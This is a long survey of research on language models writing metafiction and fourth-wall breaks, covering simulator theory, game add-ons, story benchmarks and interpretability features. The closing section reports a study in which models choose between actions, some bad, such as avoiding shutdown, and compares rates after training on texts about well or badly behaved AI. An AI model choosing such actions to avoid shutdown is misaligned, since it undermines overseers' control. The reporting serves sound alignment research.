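In 2022 a pseudonymous blogger called janus proposed thinking of such a model as a simulator and of the characters in its output as simulacra, the things it simulates. The simulator resembles a set of physical laws. Gravity acts on both men in a boxing match without favoring either, and a model can likewise produce both Augusto's pleas and Unamuno's refusals without sharing the aims of either. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, adopts this view from a background in linguistics. He writes that predicting the next piece of text ideally means simulating everything that shaped it, including the physical world, the worlds of stories, the writer's mind and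 the mind of the intended reader. He concedes that current models fall well short of this.

Predicting metafiction well can require estimating what the imagined reader knows so far. When Sterne's narrator sends "Madam" back to reread a chapter, his next line depends on what he thinks she missed. Milička also suggests that some simulated characters behave as though their world obeyed literary clichés and typical plots, which he calls an unexplored field. Reynolds and McDonell used quantum physics to describe the branches, but he prefers literary theorists' work on possible worlds, which seems sensible for a model that learns about most worlds from stories.

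In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Andreas focuses on the writer. He invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A third of the authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and a third believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article consists of ten statements by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 such articles. A simple classifier could then identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal numbers at the fifth position in an article. When he set the model's starting state to the average for one type, 89% of what it generated fitted that type, so the internal numbers affected the output.

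The odds rule shows how good the 98% is. If the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, a statement from the first set is twice as likely to come from an author who believes only that set as from one who believes everything. Five such statements in a row multiply the odds by 32. About one in sixteen authors who believe everything will draw their first five statements from a single set by chance. They make up roughly 2% of all authors, and nobody could tell them apart from the consistent ones after five statements.

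This gives a reason for self-reference to persist through a story, since one person usually writes the whole story, and a writer who has broken the fourth wall once may do so again. Andreas gives the example of a text claiming that rutabagas are sentient. Few writers would claim this, but once one has, a good prediction of the rest of the text has to fit whatever else such a writer would believe. The line "I am a fictional character" is evidence about its writer in the same way. This account fits novels better than forum quests, where the writer changes with every post and the inference about the writer has to start again.

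Real models make this inference imperfectly. Andreas quotes a version of GPT-3 continuing a sentence in which the narrator says he had never eaten grilled cheese before his mother died. In the continuation, he remembers her always making it for him as a child. No coherent writer would hold both beliefs. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but one in a story about Hobday could look like deliberate, implicit metafiction of the contradictory type that Werner Wolf describes.

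In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds observe that a chatbot's hidden instructions describe a character, and that the model continues the conversation as someone of that description might. The conversation then adds to the description or overrides it. The training text supplies a stock of characters and plots, so a chatbot in a conversation that resembles a love triangle will start to play the rejected lover. By the same reasoning, a conversation like the one in Unamuno's study should lead it to play Augusto.

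Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising performer who never settles on one part. When a chatbot has to think of an object in a game of twenty questions, it only gives answers consistent with its previous ones, without choosing an object. If the player asks for the final answer again, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues say the possible objects exist in superposition, and so do the possible characters. They describe the model as "role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath.

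The accounts overlap, but they suggest different predictions about Hobday. If the model has inferred a writer who enjoys such jokes, other characters should keep making them after Hobday leaves the kitchen. If it has picked up a self-aware character, the jokes should mostly stop when he leaves and resume when he comes back. A test could have a model continue many stories in which the only character who breaks the fourth wall leaves the room. In comics such as *Deadpool*, where only the hero knows he is in a story, the training text supports the second pattern, so the test should use a newly invented character in no particular genre.

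### What later work keeps and rejects

Marks and colleagues keep the main idea of the role-play account, which they say others had first. A model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and assistant tuning then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. In their view, the model also has to represent a story's implicit author. They add a possibility that the role-play account leaves in the background, that the story itself may change how a character behaves. In a story that resembles *Breaking Bad*, a helpful assistant could become corrupt because the plot is heading that way, even if the character had no such flaw at the start. They call this "narrative agency" and admit that it is an odd sort of agency.

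The idea fits metafiction well. Augusto learns that he is fictional because of the kind of book he is in, not because of any trait of his. If a model inferred from a story's opening that it was heading towards such a discovery, it could make even an unimaginative Hobday discover that he is fictional.

They disagree with the stricter versions of the simulator account, which hold that a tuned model is still a pure predictor and that tuning changes only which characters and contexts it treats as likely. They call this view "fine-tuning = conditioning" and consider it somewhat too strong. They also leave open whether something other than the simulated characters could have goals of its own. Shanahan and colleagues, writing about models before any such tuning, say that the simulator has no goals of its own.

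In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical characters such as Darwin and compared what the models said with the results of a truth probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal numbers to separate true statements from false ones. The average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They tested claims that are considered false today but that the character would have believed, such as the existence of a luminiferous aether. With instructions alone, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters identified itself as the character every time, but its internal representation of what is true changed little. Training it on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the false beliefs by only 0.05. A more thorough method, which also trained the model on the character's descriptions of himself, raised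 them by 0.124, and the model then defended the beliefs under challenge 62% of the time, compared with 14%.

These results support the view that most role-play is shallow, but they also show that its depth varies. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probe may partly track how likely a statement is to appear in text instead of how true it is. They also studied beliefs about the world, and their results might not carry over to a claim to be fictional, because "I am a character" isn't plainly false for an assistant in the way that "the aether exists" is.

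A predicted fourth-wall break therefore doesn't show that the character has noticed anything. When Hobday says that he has long suspected he was in a story, the line is a likely continuation of the text before it, and he need not have suspected anything in the earlier pages. As in the game of twenty questions, the answer could change if the program were asked again, and Hobday might say that he has long suspected the milkman. Within the story, it is still fine to say that Hobday knows, just as Augusto does. The wording of the line can't settle whether a model could ever have the realisation itself, beyond playing a character who has it.

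### Frequency, memory and assistant tuning

A form's share of the corpus doesn't determine how much it influences a model, as Howard's explanation of ChatGPT's SCP-style answers illustrates. Developers also repeat some sources during training and cut others. In the one relevant result that Marks and colleagues cite, Tice and colleagues added more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to a model's training text, and the finished assistant behaved worse. Adding more descriptions of well-behaved systems had the opposite effect. Frequency evidently mattered there, but the link was unusually direct because the texts were about AI systems and the test was of an AI assistant. We can't infer from this result how another thousand copies of *Mist* would affect a model.

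Even with perfect probabilities, how often breaks appear in the output also depends on how the program picks its words. Andreas generated his samples by always taking the most probable next piece. If a break had a 29% chance and the only alternative, an ordinary continuation, had 71%, a program following that rule would generally not start the break. A program that draws at random according to its probabilities would start it about 29% of the time.

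A model that continues "Reader, I" with "married him" may simply have memorized the sentence, which critics quote constantly. Reynolds and McDonell note that some points in a text have essentially one correct continuation, and that the model often gives it more than 99% probability. A famous line is such a point, so a high probability there is not evidence that the model would predict reader address in a new story. A researcher who tested models on *Jane Eyre* or *Mist* could easily mistake memorization for that more general ability. A better test would use new stories with the same cues but different names and events. If the model predicts the breaks there too, it has learned something about the form and not just the famous passages.

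Assistant tuning probably shifts the prior most of all. When someone asks a chatbot for a story, the text to predict is a story by a helpful assistant, and the share of self-referring stories in novels or fan fiction may be a poor guide to that. If tuning worked purely by conditioning, it would change the odds and leave the effect of the cues alone, and the effect would be easy to calculate. The cues here are again the novelist and the chapter, treated as unrelated, and the priors are invented:

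| Self-referring share before any cue | After both cues |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 29% |
| 5% | 81% |

Given the same two details, the story is almost certainly ordinary in the top row and probably self-referring in the bottom row. Nobody knows whether tuning raises or lowers the share of self-referring stories. Developers may prefer stories told without self-reference, which would lower it. A tuned model's habit of mentioning that it is an AI system might raise it, by making remarks about the speaker's own artificial nature more likely in general.

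The evidence on whether tuning works so simply is mixed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a plain request for a poem about cats, without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued the text as part of a computer file, much as an untuned predictor might. In another test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message that offered it a task it prefers if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while across many such pairs the untuned version usually put the two near 50%. In that test, the Assistant's preferences affected text in the user's voice. A tuned model might therefore write fewer of the fourth-wall breaks that its Assistant would dislike, even when the words belong to a character such as Hobday. Counting fourth-wall breaks in the original corpus would not reveal this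 effect.

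## Self-referring stories and characters that models have written

In 2019 people began playing text adventures in which a language model wrote the replies. These games used GPT-2 and the first version of GPT-3, which had no assistant tuning. When their stories broke from the fiction, the cause can't have been a habit of mentioning AI learned from that tuning.

### Text adventures without an author

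AI Weirdness' *Dungeon crawling or lucid dreaming* (2019) quotes samples from a game whose maker had fine-tuned GPT-2 on classics such as *Zork*. The game introduced a figure called Urbzig as "the patron saint of Zork", making the title of another game part of its own story. When the player told Harry Potter to walk across a rainbow, the game replied that he couldn't because the rainbow was extremely wide, then added in square brackets, "Unfortunately, the direction of travel is a lot more interesting than you think". Infocom's games often used brackets for the program's remarks to the player. GPT-2 had apparently learned the brackets and the tone, although its remark didn't report any limit of the program.

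Nick Walton, a student, released the first version of AI Dungeon that April, after a hackathon. *2019*, an essay on the game, reports that its output tended to get stuck in loops or lose all logic, and Walton wrote that it was still some way from replacing human game masters. *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021) reports that his company, Latitude, launched a stronger version in December 2019 and got early access to a more powerful OpenAI model the next summer.

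TV Tropes records that AI Dungeon would randomly print "The end" or "Click here to continue", phrases left over from its training texts. Both are meant for someone reading a web page, and AI Dungeon had nothing to click. No character says them or reacts to them, so they break the fourth wall only in the sense that a printer's mark in the margin of a novel would. Better cleaning of the training text would have prevented many of them.

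The wiki's editors blame some of the game's other confusion on players who wrote "I open the door" instead of "you open the door". Typing "I" gave the model an unusual cue about who was speaking. The developers eventually put the word "you" next to the input box.

Critics disagree about whether such slips made players think about the machine. Escouflaire counts AI Dungeon's lapses, including unrequested sexual content, as breaks that pulled players out of the story. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* argues that AI Dungeon let people interact with the system uncritically, in contrast to a chatbot project with a more deliberate narrative frame. Both could be right, since players who were bothered had a reason to post about it, while the rest kept playing.

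### GPT-3 characters who work it out

Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* reports that janus, the blogger who proposed the simulator account of language models, could get GPT-3 to write stories whose characters gradually realize that some kind of fiction engine is writing them. Some of the characters even made good guesses about what GPT-3 is.

Janus found that this happened most often after the model made a mistake. For example, a character in a Victorian story might take out a cell phone. GPT-3 then continues the text as if a writer had put the phone there on purpose. Few ordinary Victorian stories contain a cell phone, but stories about dreams, time travel or simulated worlds might, so the phone is strong evidence that the story is of this odder kind. In such a story, a character may well ask why she has a phone, and her question makes further questions likely.

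This explanation is convincing, but the evidence is one enthusiast's experience, and the effect came "with the right prompts". We don't know how often GPT-3 wrote such stories without them.

Selection makes the early samples hard to interpret even when the prompt didn't invite self-reference. Suppose a model breaks the fourth wall in 2% of its stories (an invented rate). Somebody who generates 100 stories has an 87% chance of getting at least one with a break, and that is the one worth posting. Selecting continuations as the story is written has an even larger effect. A writer who picks the best of four continuations ten times in a row ends up with one of about a million possible stories (4^10). She could lead a character to self-awareness this way even if no single step was unusual.

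People who judged the quality of GPT-3's fiction also relied on selected samples. Kommers, Hemment and colleagues (2026) recall in *The House with a Million Windows* that the scholars Elkins and Chun judged in 2020 that "selective" outputs could pass as student work. Samples from AI Dungeon can even be credited to the wrong model. When players began a story with their own text, GPT-2 wrote the first reply and GPT-3 wrote the later ones, but many players didn't know this.

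### Skyrim characters who name the game

Mantella, the *Skyrim* add-on whose characters talked about video games, came out in August 2023. One program transcribes what the player says into a microphone, a language model writes the character's answer, and another program reads it aloud. When Escouflaire described it in early 2025, the model was GPT-4o or Llama 3, both of which have assistant-tuned versions.

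Escouflaire writes that many players reported characters who mentioned being AI unprompted, but his two recorded examples come from streamers, who have an audience to entertain. In one, a character named Sjorvar says that his favorites are the Elder Scrolls games, which include *Skyrim*. He singles out *Oblivion*, an earlier game, "due to its engrossing storyline and immersive open-world experience". Escouflaire says that the streamer succeeded in "forcing" the character to mention the series, so the remark was not spontaneous.

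The other example is the character who asked a French streamer what brought him to chat "if I'm just a video game character". Escouflaire doesn't report what the streamer had said just before, but the "if" makes it sound as though he had told the character what he was. If so, the model was only accepting the streamer's premise.

Only the second of these lines is clearly a fourth-wall break. Sjorvar talks like a man who plays video games, but he never says he is in one. She-Hulk's world has comic books about her, but Sjorvar's has no video games, so his remark is a mistake about his world and doesn't show that he has discovered he is a character. Escouflaire classifies it as rhetorical metalepsis, which is fair if we go by its effect on the player.

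Escouflaire extends the idea a long way, arguing that chatbot errors can also have a metaleptic effect because they remind people that a machine is answering. His examples come from Character.AI, where users talk to chatbots that play characters. One user complained that a character in a Victorian role-play had pulled out a flip phone, and another user's Batman began writing random words and numbers. This is a reasonable description of how such errors feel, but counting every error would measure the model's quality rather than its use of self-reference. The flip phone is the same kind of mistake as the one in janus's example, but the user didn't report that the character wondered about it.

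Escouflaire's article is a position paper, and he presents his cases as illustrations. It does not report how often such cases occur, which would require counting all the conversations, including the ordinary ones. Any rate would also apply to only one set-up, because players choose the model themselves. According to Nexus Mods' *Mantella*, the add-on connects by default to a service offering free models for up to 100 requests a day, and it also works with models on the player's own computer.

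Other research on such characters has different aims. *Modding Skyrim with Generative AI* (Paz, Freitas and Rolim, 2025) studies how people on YouTube have taken up Mantella, and *LLM-Powered NPCs* (2026) uses interviews and observation to study how the add-on affects immersion. Alpi's *Conversational Non Player Characters* comes closer to measuring how often characters break the fourth wall. He had models of different sizes play particular game characters, with contexts of different lengths, and studied "derailment", meaning answers that depart from the given context. Derailment includes a baker who forgets that he is a baker as well as one who says he is in a game, so the derailment rate could only put an upper limit on how often characters break the fourth wall.

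### Three sources of an unscripted break

When a character steps out of the story and nobody has asked for it, the line may come from a convention of fiction, from facts about the game, or from assistant tuning. Suppose that a language model voiced Hobday in *Hobday's Kitchen*, the text adventure. These invented lines show how the three might differ:

| Source | What Hobday says | Cues that favour this reading |
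|---|---|---|
| A convention of fiction | "You again. Every time you type, I have to put the kettle on." | The line has an attitude and fits the plot; the story has already hinted at a reader or an author |
| Facts about the game | "I prefer Release 2, which fixed the puzzle with the back door." | Titles, versions or a reviewer's phrases; nobody in the story finds the remark strange |
| Assistant tuning | "As an AI language model, I don't have a cat, but I can help you look for one." | Stock wording, an apology or an offer of help; often follows a question about feelings or a request the model won't fulfil |

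By these cues, Sjorvar's praise of *Oblivion* is mainly a leak of facts. Its phrases could come from any review of *Oblivion*, and the model may have needed little prompting to produce them. "Skyrim" is both the province where the character lives and the title of a game that people have written a great deal about. For a model playing a man from Skyrim, the word is therefore a cue for both fantasy dialogue and game reviews. The streamer's questions about games would have favoured the reviews.

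The source of the French character's question is harder to identify. "Video game character" could be a fact about him or a stock idea from stories like *Doki Doki Literature Club*. Asking what brings someone to chat is a little like a helpful assistant's greeting, but the reproachful "just" is more typical of a character who has had bad news. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that the player told him he was a video game character, in which case all three sources could have contributed to the wording.

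A researcher could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time and running each version many times. If the line disappears when an untuned version of the model plays the same scene, tuning probably caused it. If it disappears when the scene moves to a newly invented game that nobody has reviewed, a leak of facts probably caused it. If the line still appears after both changes, it is more likely to come from fiction, particularly if it becomes more frequent when the scene contains a hint that someone is watching.

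The three sources also influence one another. Escouflaire mentions that in March 2024 journalists at 404 Media found phrases such as "As an AI language model" in over a hundred academic papers, whose authors had evidently pasted text from a chatbot without reading it. Future models may train on those papers and on the many jokes about the phrase, which are now on the web too. An untuned model trained on recent text could therefore produce the assistant's disclaimer simply because people have published it so often. This was hardly possible for GPT-2 in 2019.

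### A story about AI and grief

In March 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted on X a short story written by a model the company had not yet released. Coyne quotes the prompt in *Metafiction and melancholy*: "Please write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief." Altman said the story was the first piece of AI writing that had really struck him, and that it "got the vibe of metafiction so right".

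The narrator is a language model. It begins by admitting that it is following instructions, and lists them. It then invents a woman called Mila, who has lost someone called Kai and types questions about him to the machine. It explains her name by what tends to appear with it in the training data. Later it says that metafiction requires it to show the scaffolding, and admits that neither Mila nor Kai exists. It also addresses the reader and imagines waving goodbye from the edge of the page.

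Most of these devices are older than computers. Barth's narrator in "Lost in the Funhouse" also comments on how to write a story, and Fowles's narrator also admits that his characters are imaginary. The new element is that the narrator's admission is partly true. The narrator claims to be a language model following a prompt, and a language model did write the text from that prompt. But Mila and the narrator's memories of her visits are invented. A reader who knows the opening is true can easily take the grief that follows as true too, and this gives the story much of its force.

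The novelist Jeanette Winterson praised the story in *The Guardian* as beautiful and moving. A writer at the technology site TechCrunch compared the model to an annoying member of a high-school fiction club. Coyne skimmed some of the 2,700 replies on X and found that most of the negative ones criticised the story's quality, while others objected to AI developers intruding on literature at all. His own criticism is that metafiction plays with ideas of authorship and self, so choosing it lets the industry hint that its machines are becoming self-aware.

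Coyne's criticism is a good one, and the prompt supports it. Altman asked for metafiction about AI, and an AI narrator who comments on its own writing is the most obvious way to comply. The story shows that a model could combine metafictional devices skilfully on request, but it isn't evidence that models tend to write about themselves. Altman also posted only one story and didn't say how many others he had read.

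Coyne gave ChatGPT a similar prompt, asking for a metafictional story about AI and melancholy based on his 2013 blog post, and published the result unedited. Its characters are "the model", which tries to plot every feeling on a chart, and "the Reader", who fed it the blog post and keeps telling it that it has missed the point. The model invents a pilgrim, then an archivist, and finally proposes that melancholy is what people feel when a system without a past repeats their own past to them. It ends the story there because endings are among the few things it can predict with confidence.

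The phrase "your 2013 post" is out of place in this story, because a few paragraphs earlier the narrator refers to "the Reader's own earlier words" in the third person. The real Coyne wrote that post, so the narrator has gone from describing a character to addressing the user. In a Calvino novel this shift would be deliberate, but here we can't tell from the text whether it is deliberate or comes from a chatbot's habit of answering the person who typed the request.

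Kommers and colleagues also use metafiction, but in their system people designed it. A character called the Gatekeeper asks the user for a story from their own life, and a language model retells it in several literary styles, each presented as a window in a house. The system's self-reference therefore likewise doesn't show what the model would do unasked.

### Models compared with human writers

To learn how often models write metafiction unasked, researchers need many stories whose prompts don't request it, and human stories to compare them with. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) have come closest in *StoryScope*. They took 10,272 published short stories from Books3, had a model turn each one into a writing prompt of up to 120 words, and gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Gemini 3 Flash then answered 304 questions about every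 story, including how far the story breaks the boundary between its world and the reader, and how often it addresses the reader directly.

Human writers scored higher on both breaking the fourth wall (0.67 against 0.39) and addressing the reader (0.28 against 0.07). Russell and colleagues give these figures as percentages in their discussion, but their appendix shows that they are averages on scales with several steps. Such an average can't be read as a share of stories, though it does set limits on that share.

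The scale for reader address has three steps: never, occasional asides, and frequent. If these count as 0, 1 and 2, an average of 0.28 could mean that 28% of human stories contain occasional asides, or that 14% address the reader frequently, or any mixture of the two. The fourth-wall scale has four steps, from no breaking to radical violations. The lowest must count as 0, since the averages are below 1, so the highest counts as 3. The possible shares are then:

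| | Human average | Model average | Human stories with any | Model stories with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the fourth wall | 0.67 | 0.39 | 22–67% | 13–39% |
| Addressing the reader | 0.28 | 0.07 | 14–28% | 4–7% |

The two ranges for reader address don't overlap, and at least twice as many human stories as model stories address their readers. The ranges for breaking the fourth wall do overlap, so the averages are consistent with models breaking it mildly in more stories and human writers breaking it radically in fewer. That seems unlikely, but only the full distribution can rule it out. Russell and colleagues have released the labels for the stories, so someone could calculate the exact shares.

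There is still no separate figure for fiction-aware characters. The yes-or-no question named "Fourth-Wall Breaking" covers only narration that addresses the reader. Its instructions exclude dialogue within the story, which rules out Augusto's argument with Unamuno. The four-step question is broad enough to include that argument, but it groups such scenes with every "dear reader" address.

The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the human writers chose how to tell their stories, while the models worked from summaries that concentrated on characters, setting and conflict. If a human story's narrator chatted with the reader and the summary left this out, the human story still got credit for it. Length may matter as well. The human stories averaged about 6,400 words, while those by Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi averaged around 3,000, which left less room for asides. Russell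 and colleagues showed that length doesn't explain how well their classifier tells human stories from model stories overall, but they didn't report this check for reader address. Two people also checked Gemini's labels on 12 stories and mostly agreed with them, but this gives at most 12 judgements about any one question.

In *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, Sedaghat Payam (2026) compared the models' stories and found that two models given the same prompt wrote stories about 41% closer together, on average, than two models given different prompts on similar subjects. His measure of closeness includes reader address but leaves out the group of questions that includes the one about the fourth wall. He warns against treating such a result as a tendency of the models regardless of prompt. By the same reasoning, the low averages for self-reference apply to these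 prompts and might be higher with others, as Altman's request shows in an extreme form.

Even with these reservations, the gap in reader address is large. Models' narrators address the reader less often than human narrators do, even though they comment explicitly on the story's theme more often (77% of the time, compared with 52%). Human writers also name real books and authors about twice as often, in 47% of stories compared with 24%, which fits the models' more general tendency not to refer to anything outside the story.

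Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER in the Machine*, classify characters by eight pairs of qualities, such as how stylized or how whole they are. Whether a character knows it is fictional would be a natural addition to this scheme. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) finds that four models write more than human authors about places as characters perceive them, and less about places as settings for action.

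All five models in Russell and colleagues' comparison are assistant-tuned, so the results don't show whether the models address readers too little because of their training text or because of the tuning. Tuning is a plausible cause, because at least some models have trained on Books3, whose human authors addressed their readers more than the models did. But quality filters and the large amount of non-fiction on the web could also be responsible. Running the same prompts through the untuned version of an open model would help to distinguish these explanations.

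## Experiments on what fiction leaves in a model

Researchers can find out how one kind of text affects a model by training two models whose training data differ only in that text, then comparing them. Roland and So did this with novels. They trained two copies of BERT, a model that fills in hidden words, on 2 billion words each. The Wiki Model's training data came only from Wikipedia articles. The Full Model's combined 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with 500 million words of novels from a new version of BookCorpus that they collected in 2021.

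They then took passages that neither model had trained on, hid one word at a time, and counted how often each model's top guess was right:

| Test passages | Wiki Model | Full Model |
|---|---|---|
| Novels | 54% | 66% |
| Wikipedia articles | 65% | 63% |

On the novels, the Full Model gained about 1.03 bits per word over the Wiki Model, which means it typically gave the hidden word about twice the probability. Based on the penalties that Roland and So report, the typical probability was about 9% for the Wiki Model and about 19% for the Full Model.

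More surprisingly, the Full Model did worse on Wikipedia overall but consistently better on a couple of dozen words, including "you", "your", "she", "him", "know", "want" and "would". It did worse on names, and "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words on which it fell furthest behind. Roland and So conclude that novels make a model better at tracking who is who in a text, because a pronoun usually refers to somebody already introduced. This explanation fits "she" and "him" better than "you". The improved words also include "scorer" and the pound sign, which romance novels seem unlikely to explain.

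The Full Model's improvement on "you" could come from ordinary dialogue rather than from narrators addressing readers, which would make it relevant to metafiction. An encyclopedia uses "you" mainly in quotations and titles, where training on dialogue could help. Roland and So connect some of the words that the model predicts better with dialogue. For example, "wouldn't" never appears outside quotation marks in their test articles.

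They also ranked the passages from novels by how much the Full Model had gained on each, and read the top passage by each of up to fifty authors. Every one had several characters talking, thinking or touching, and most came from a turning point in the plot. In one, a film star in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and realises that he wants to argue with her. Their account of these passages doesn't mention narrators' asides. The sentences that the Full Model generated were similar. About half contained dialogue, and another quarter narrated characters' thoughts or actions. In one of these, the narrator recalls that "for the first time i felt like i'd just read a fairy tale", which a real person might also say after an odd evening.

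BERT may still have learned something about asides. The ranking favours passages where training on an encyclopedia helps least. An aside about authors, chapters and readers is probably the part of a novel that most resembles an encyclopedia article about novels, so the Wiki Model may already have predicted its words fairly well.

Roland and So tested the effect of novels as a whole and did not isolate metafiction. They also did not train a third model on Wikipedia plus film subtitles or forum posts, which are also full of "you" and "want", so some of the gain may come from informal English rather than fiction. BERT is also a small model from 2018, and it predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. It can guess a word hidden in "Reader, I married him" partly from the words that follow, whereas a chatbot has to predict the start of a fourth-wall break from the preceding text alone.

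### The fourth-wall feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked inside a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, after its assistant tuning. For each piece of text, a model like this computes a long list of numbers called activations. Single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so Templeton and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the whole list as a sum of directions, which they call features:

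> activations ≈ constant + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Training penalises the autoencoder for reconstructing the activations badly and for giving features large strengths, so it learns to use few features at a time. The smallest of the three autoencoders had about a million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average piece of text. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages where it is strongest. For example, one feature is strongest on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

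Templeton and colleagues asked the model four questions about itself, such as "What is it like to be you?" and "How do you feel?" They collected the features that were most active across these questions and dropped any that were also active when they asked about the weather. They list twelve. One of them stands for characters who "become aware of their fictional status and break the fourth wall". The other eleven were:

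| Theme | Features |
|---|---|
| Machines | Robots or AIs called "he" or "she"; androids and cyborgs; an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity; statements that machines lack consciousness or feelings |
| Spirits and confinement | Ghosts, souls and angels; being trapped, for instance in a bottle |
| Manners and work | Saying "I'm fine" without meaning it; doing a service job |
| Grammar | Words like "I" and "me"; quotation marks and reported speech; negation |

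Templeton and colleagues warn that an active feature for dangerous AI doesn't mean that the model has malicious goals, and that a feature for self-awareness doesn't mean that it is self-aware. A model might use a feature for emotions just to say that it has none. Similarly, the fourth-wall feature doesn't necessarily mean that Claude thinks of itself as a character who has found out the truth. The feature might help Claude say that it is a program and not a person, since a character who tells the audience that he is invented makes a similar statement.

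In many stories, someone asks an artificial being how it feels, and the being then discovers what it is. The feature could also be active because the question resembles those scenes, whatever the model goes on to answer. The weather question is a weak control because, unlike the other four, it is about neither the person addressed nor anyone's inner life. "What is it like to be a nurse?" would have been a useful addition. The label describes the passages where the feature is strongest, but a weaker response can have a broader cause, such as any talk of awareness.

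The list shows which features were active but not how they affected the answers. Templeton and colleagues did test the effect of another feature, which responds to assistants in dialogue. When they set it to a strongly negative value and asked "Who are you?", the model replied, "I am a person who is here to help you." Researchers could suppress the fourth-wall feature in the same way and see whether the answers to the four questions change.

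There is better evidence that the feature exists than of what it does. An autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature for something that hardly ever recurs in the activations, so the model probably represents fourth-wall breaking as a distinct pattern. Templeton and colleagues found that autoencoders tend to have to be larger to have features for rarer concepts. The fourth-wall feature appeared in the smallest of the three autoencoders, which suggests that the convention isn't extremely rare in the text. But many features respond to discussions of a thing as well as to examples of it, so wiki entries about Deadpool may have contributed as much to this feature as his own lines.

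### Directions for characters and for the Assistant

In later work, *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and averaged each model's activations over its answers to the same 240 questions in each role. These averages varied mainly along one dimension, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end, close to the model's default Assistant, and bards and ghosts at the other. The dimension was very similar in all three models. When Lu and colleagues ran the same answers through an untuned version of one model, they got almost the same result, so the arrangement probably comes from the original training text.

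Pushing the activations away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to take on a role completely. When told to be an economist, Qwen 3 normally wrote that Alibaba had developed it, but after the push it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Conversation alone could also move a model along the line. Discussions of coding kept the models near the Assistant, while philosophical talk about AI moved them away. Some of the messages with the largest effect accused the model of acting, as in "still performing the 'I'm constrained by my training' routine". This is a little like Unamuno telling Augusto that he is a fictional character. But the models also moved away when users confided their distress or asked for writing in a particular voice, so the shift isn't specific to self-reference. The same method could locate characters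 who know they are fictional. A researcher would have a model play a detective, then the same detective knowing he is in a novel, and compare the two directions.

The closest thing to a fourth-wall break in this kind of research comes from Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*. They had Google's small tuned model Gemma 3 4B answer as the Assistant, play one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or write a story. They then strengthened or suppressed sparse autoencoder features, one at a time, to change its behaviour.

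When Danilov and colleagues strengthened any of four features in an early layer of the model, it commented on the role or story as the Assistant instead of playing the role or writing the story. One feature produced advice on how to play the character or write the story, and another produced a description of what playing the part would feel like. Three of the four drew comments from the Assistant even after the character had given a reply. The researchers also steered the model in 150 random directions, and none had this effect.

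With such a feature strengthened, a model that was playing Hobday might write (this line is invented):

> To play Hobday convincingly, I would focus on his quiet worry about the cat.

This remark interrupts the fiction, but Hobday learns nothing from it because it comes from the level above him, like an author's note. In the *Skyrim* conversations, it would count as a product of assistant tuning rather than a convention of fiction.

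Some features work in the opposite direction. Two were active in every sample where the user asked for a story and in most of the role-play, but in only 8% and 4% of ordinary Assistant answers. When Danilov and colleagues suppressed them, the characters became simpler, and the text often began with the kind of preamble a chatbot gives before a story. So whether a model writes as Hobday or about Hobday seems to depend partly on internal states that have little to do with what it has learned about metafiction.

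They also found that a feature for Gemma's identity as a Google language model was active in 11% to 68% of the samples in which it role-played a character, depending on the character, but in at most 2.2% of the stories it wrote. If this holds for other models, a chatbot should be more likely to reveal that it is an AI when it plays Hobday than when it tells a story about him. The *Skyrim* characters who talked about being AI were role-played, which is consistent with this.

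Danilov and colleagues didn't count such slips, however, and their samples were only 50 tokens long, barely long enough to begin a story. All the prompts involved strong emotions. A language model described what each feature did, and people checked the descriptions. Danilov and colleagues report that their main results also hold for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Adding and removing text about AI

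Studies of features show what a model represents but not which documents it learned from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the documents, training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove documents about AI, about 9% of the total, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing serious decisions. The AI systems behave well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

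Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of short scenarios in which an AI chooses between two actions. The bad action usually had some appeal for the AI, such as avoiding a shutdown. These are the shares of bad choices before any assistant tuning:

| Training text | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without documents about AI | 31% | 22% |
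| With badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| With well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios that the documents didn't cover. The bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over.

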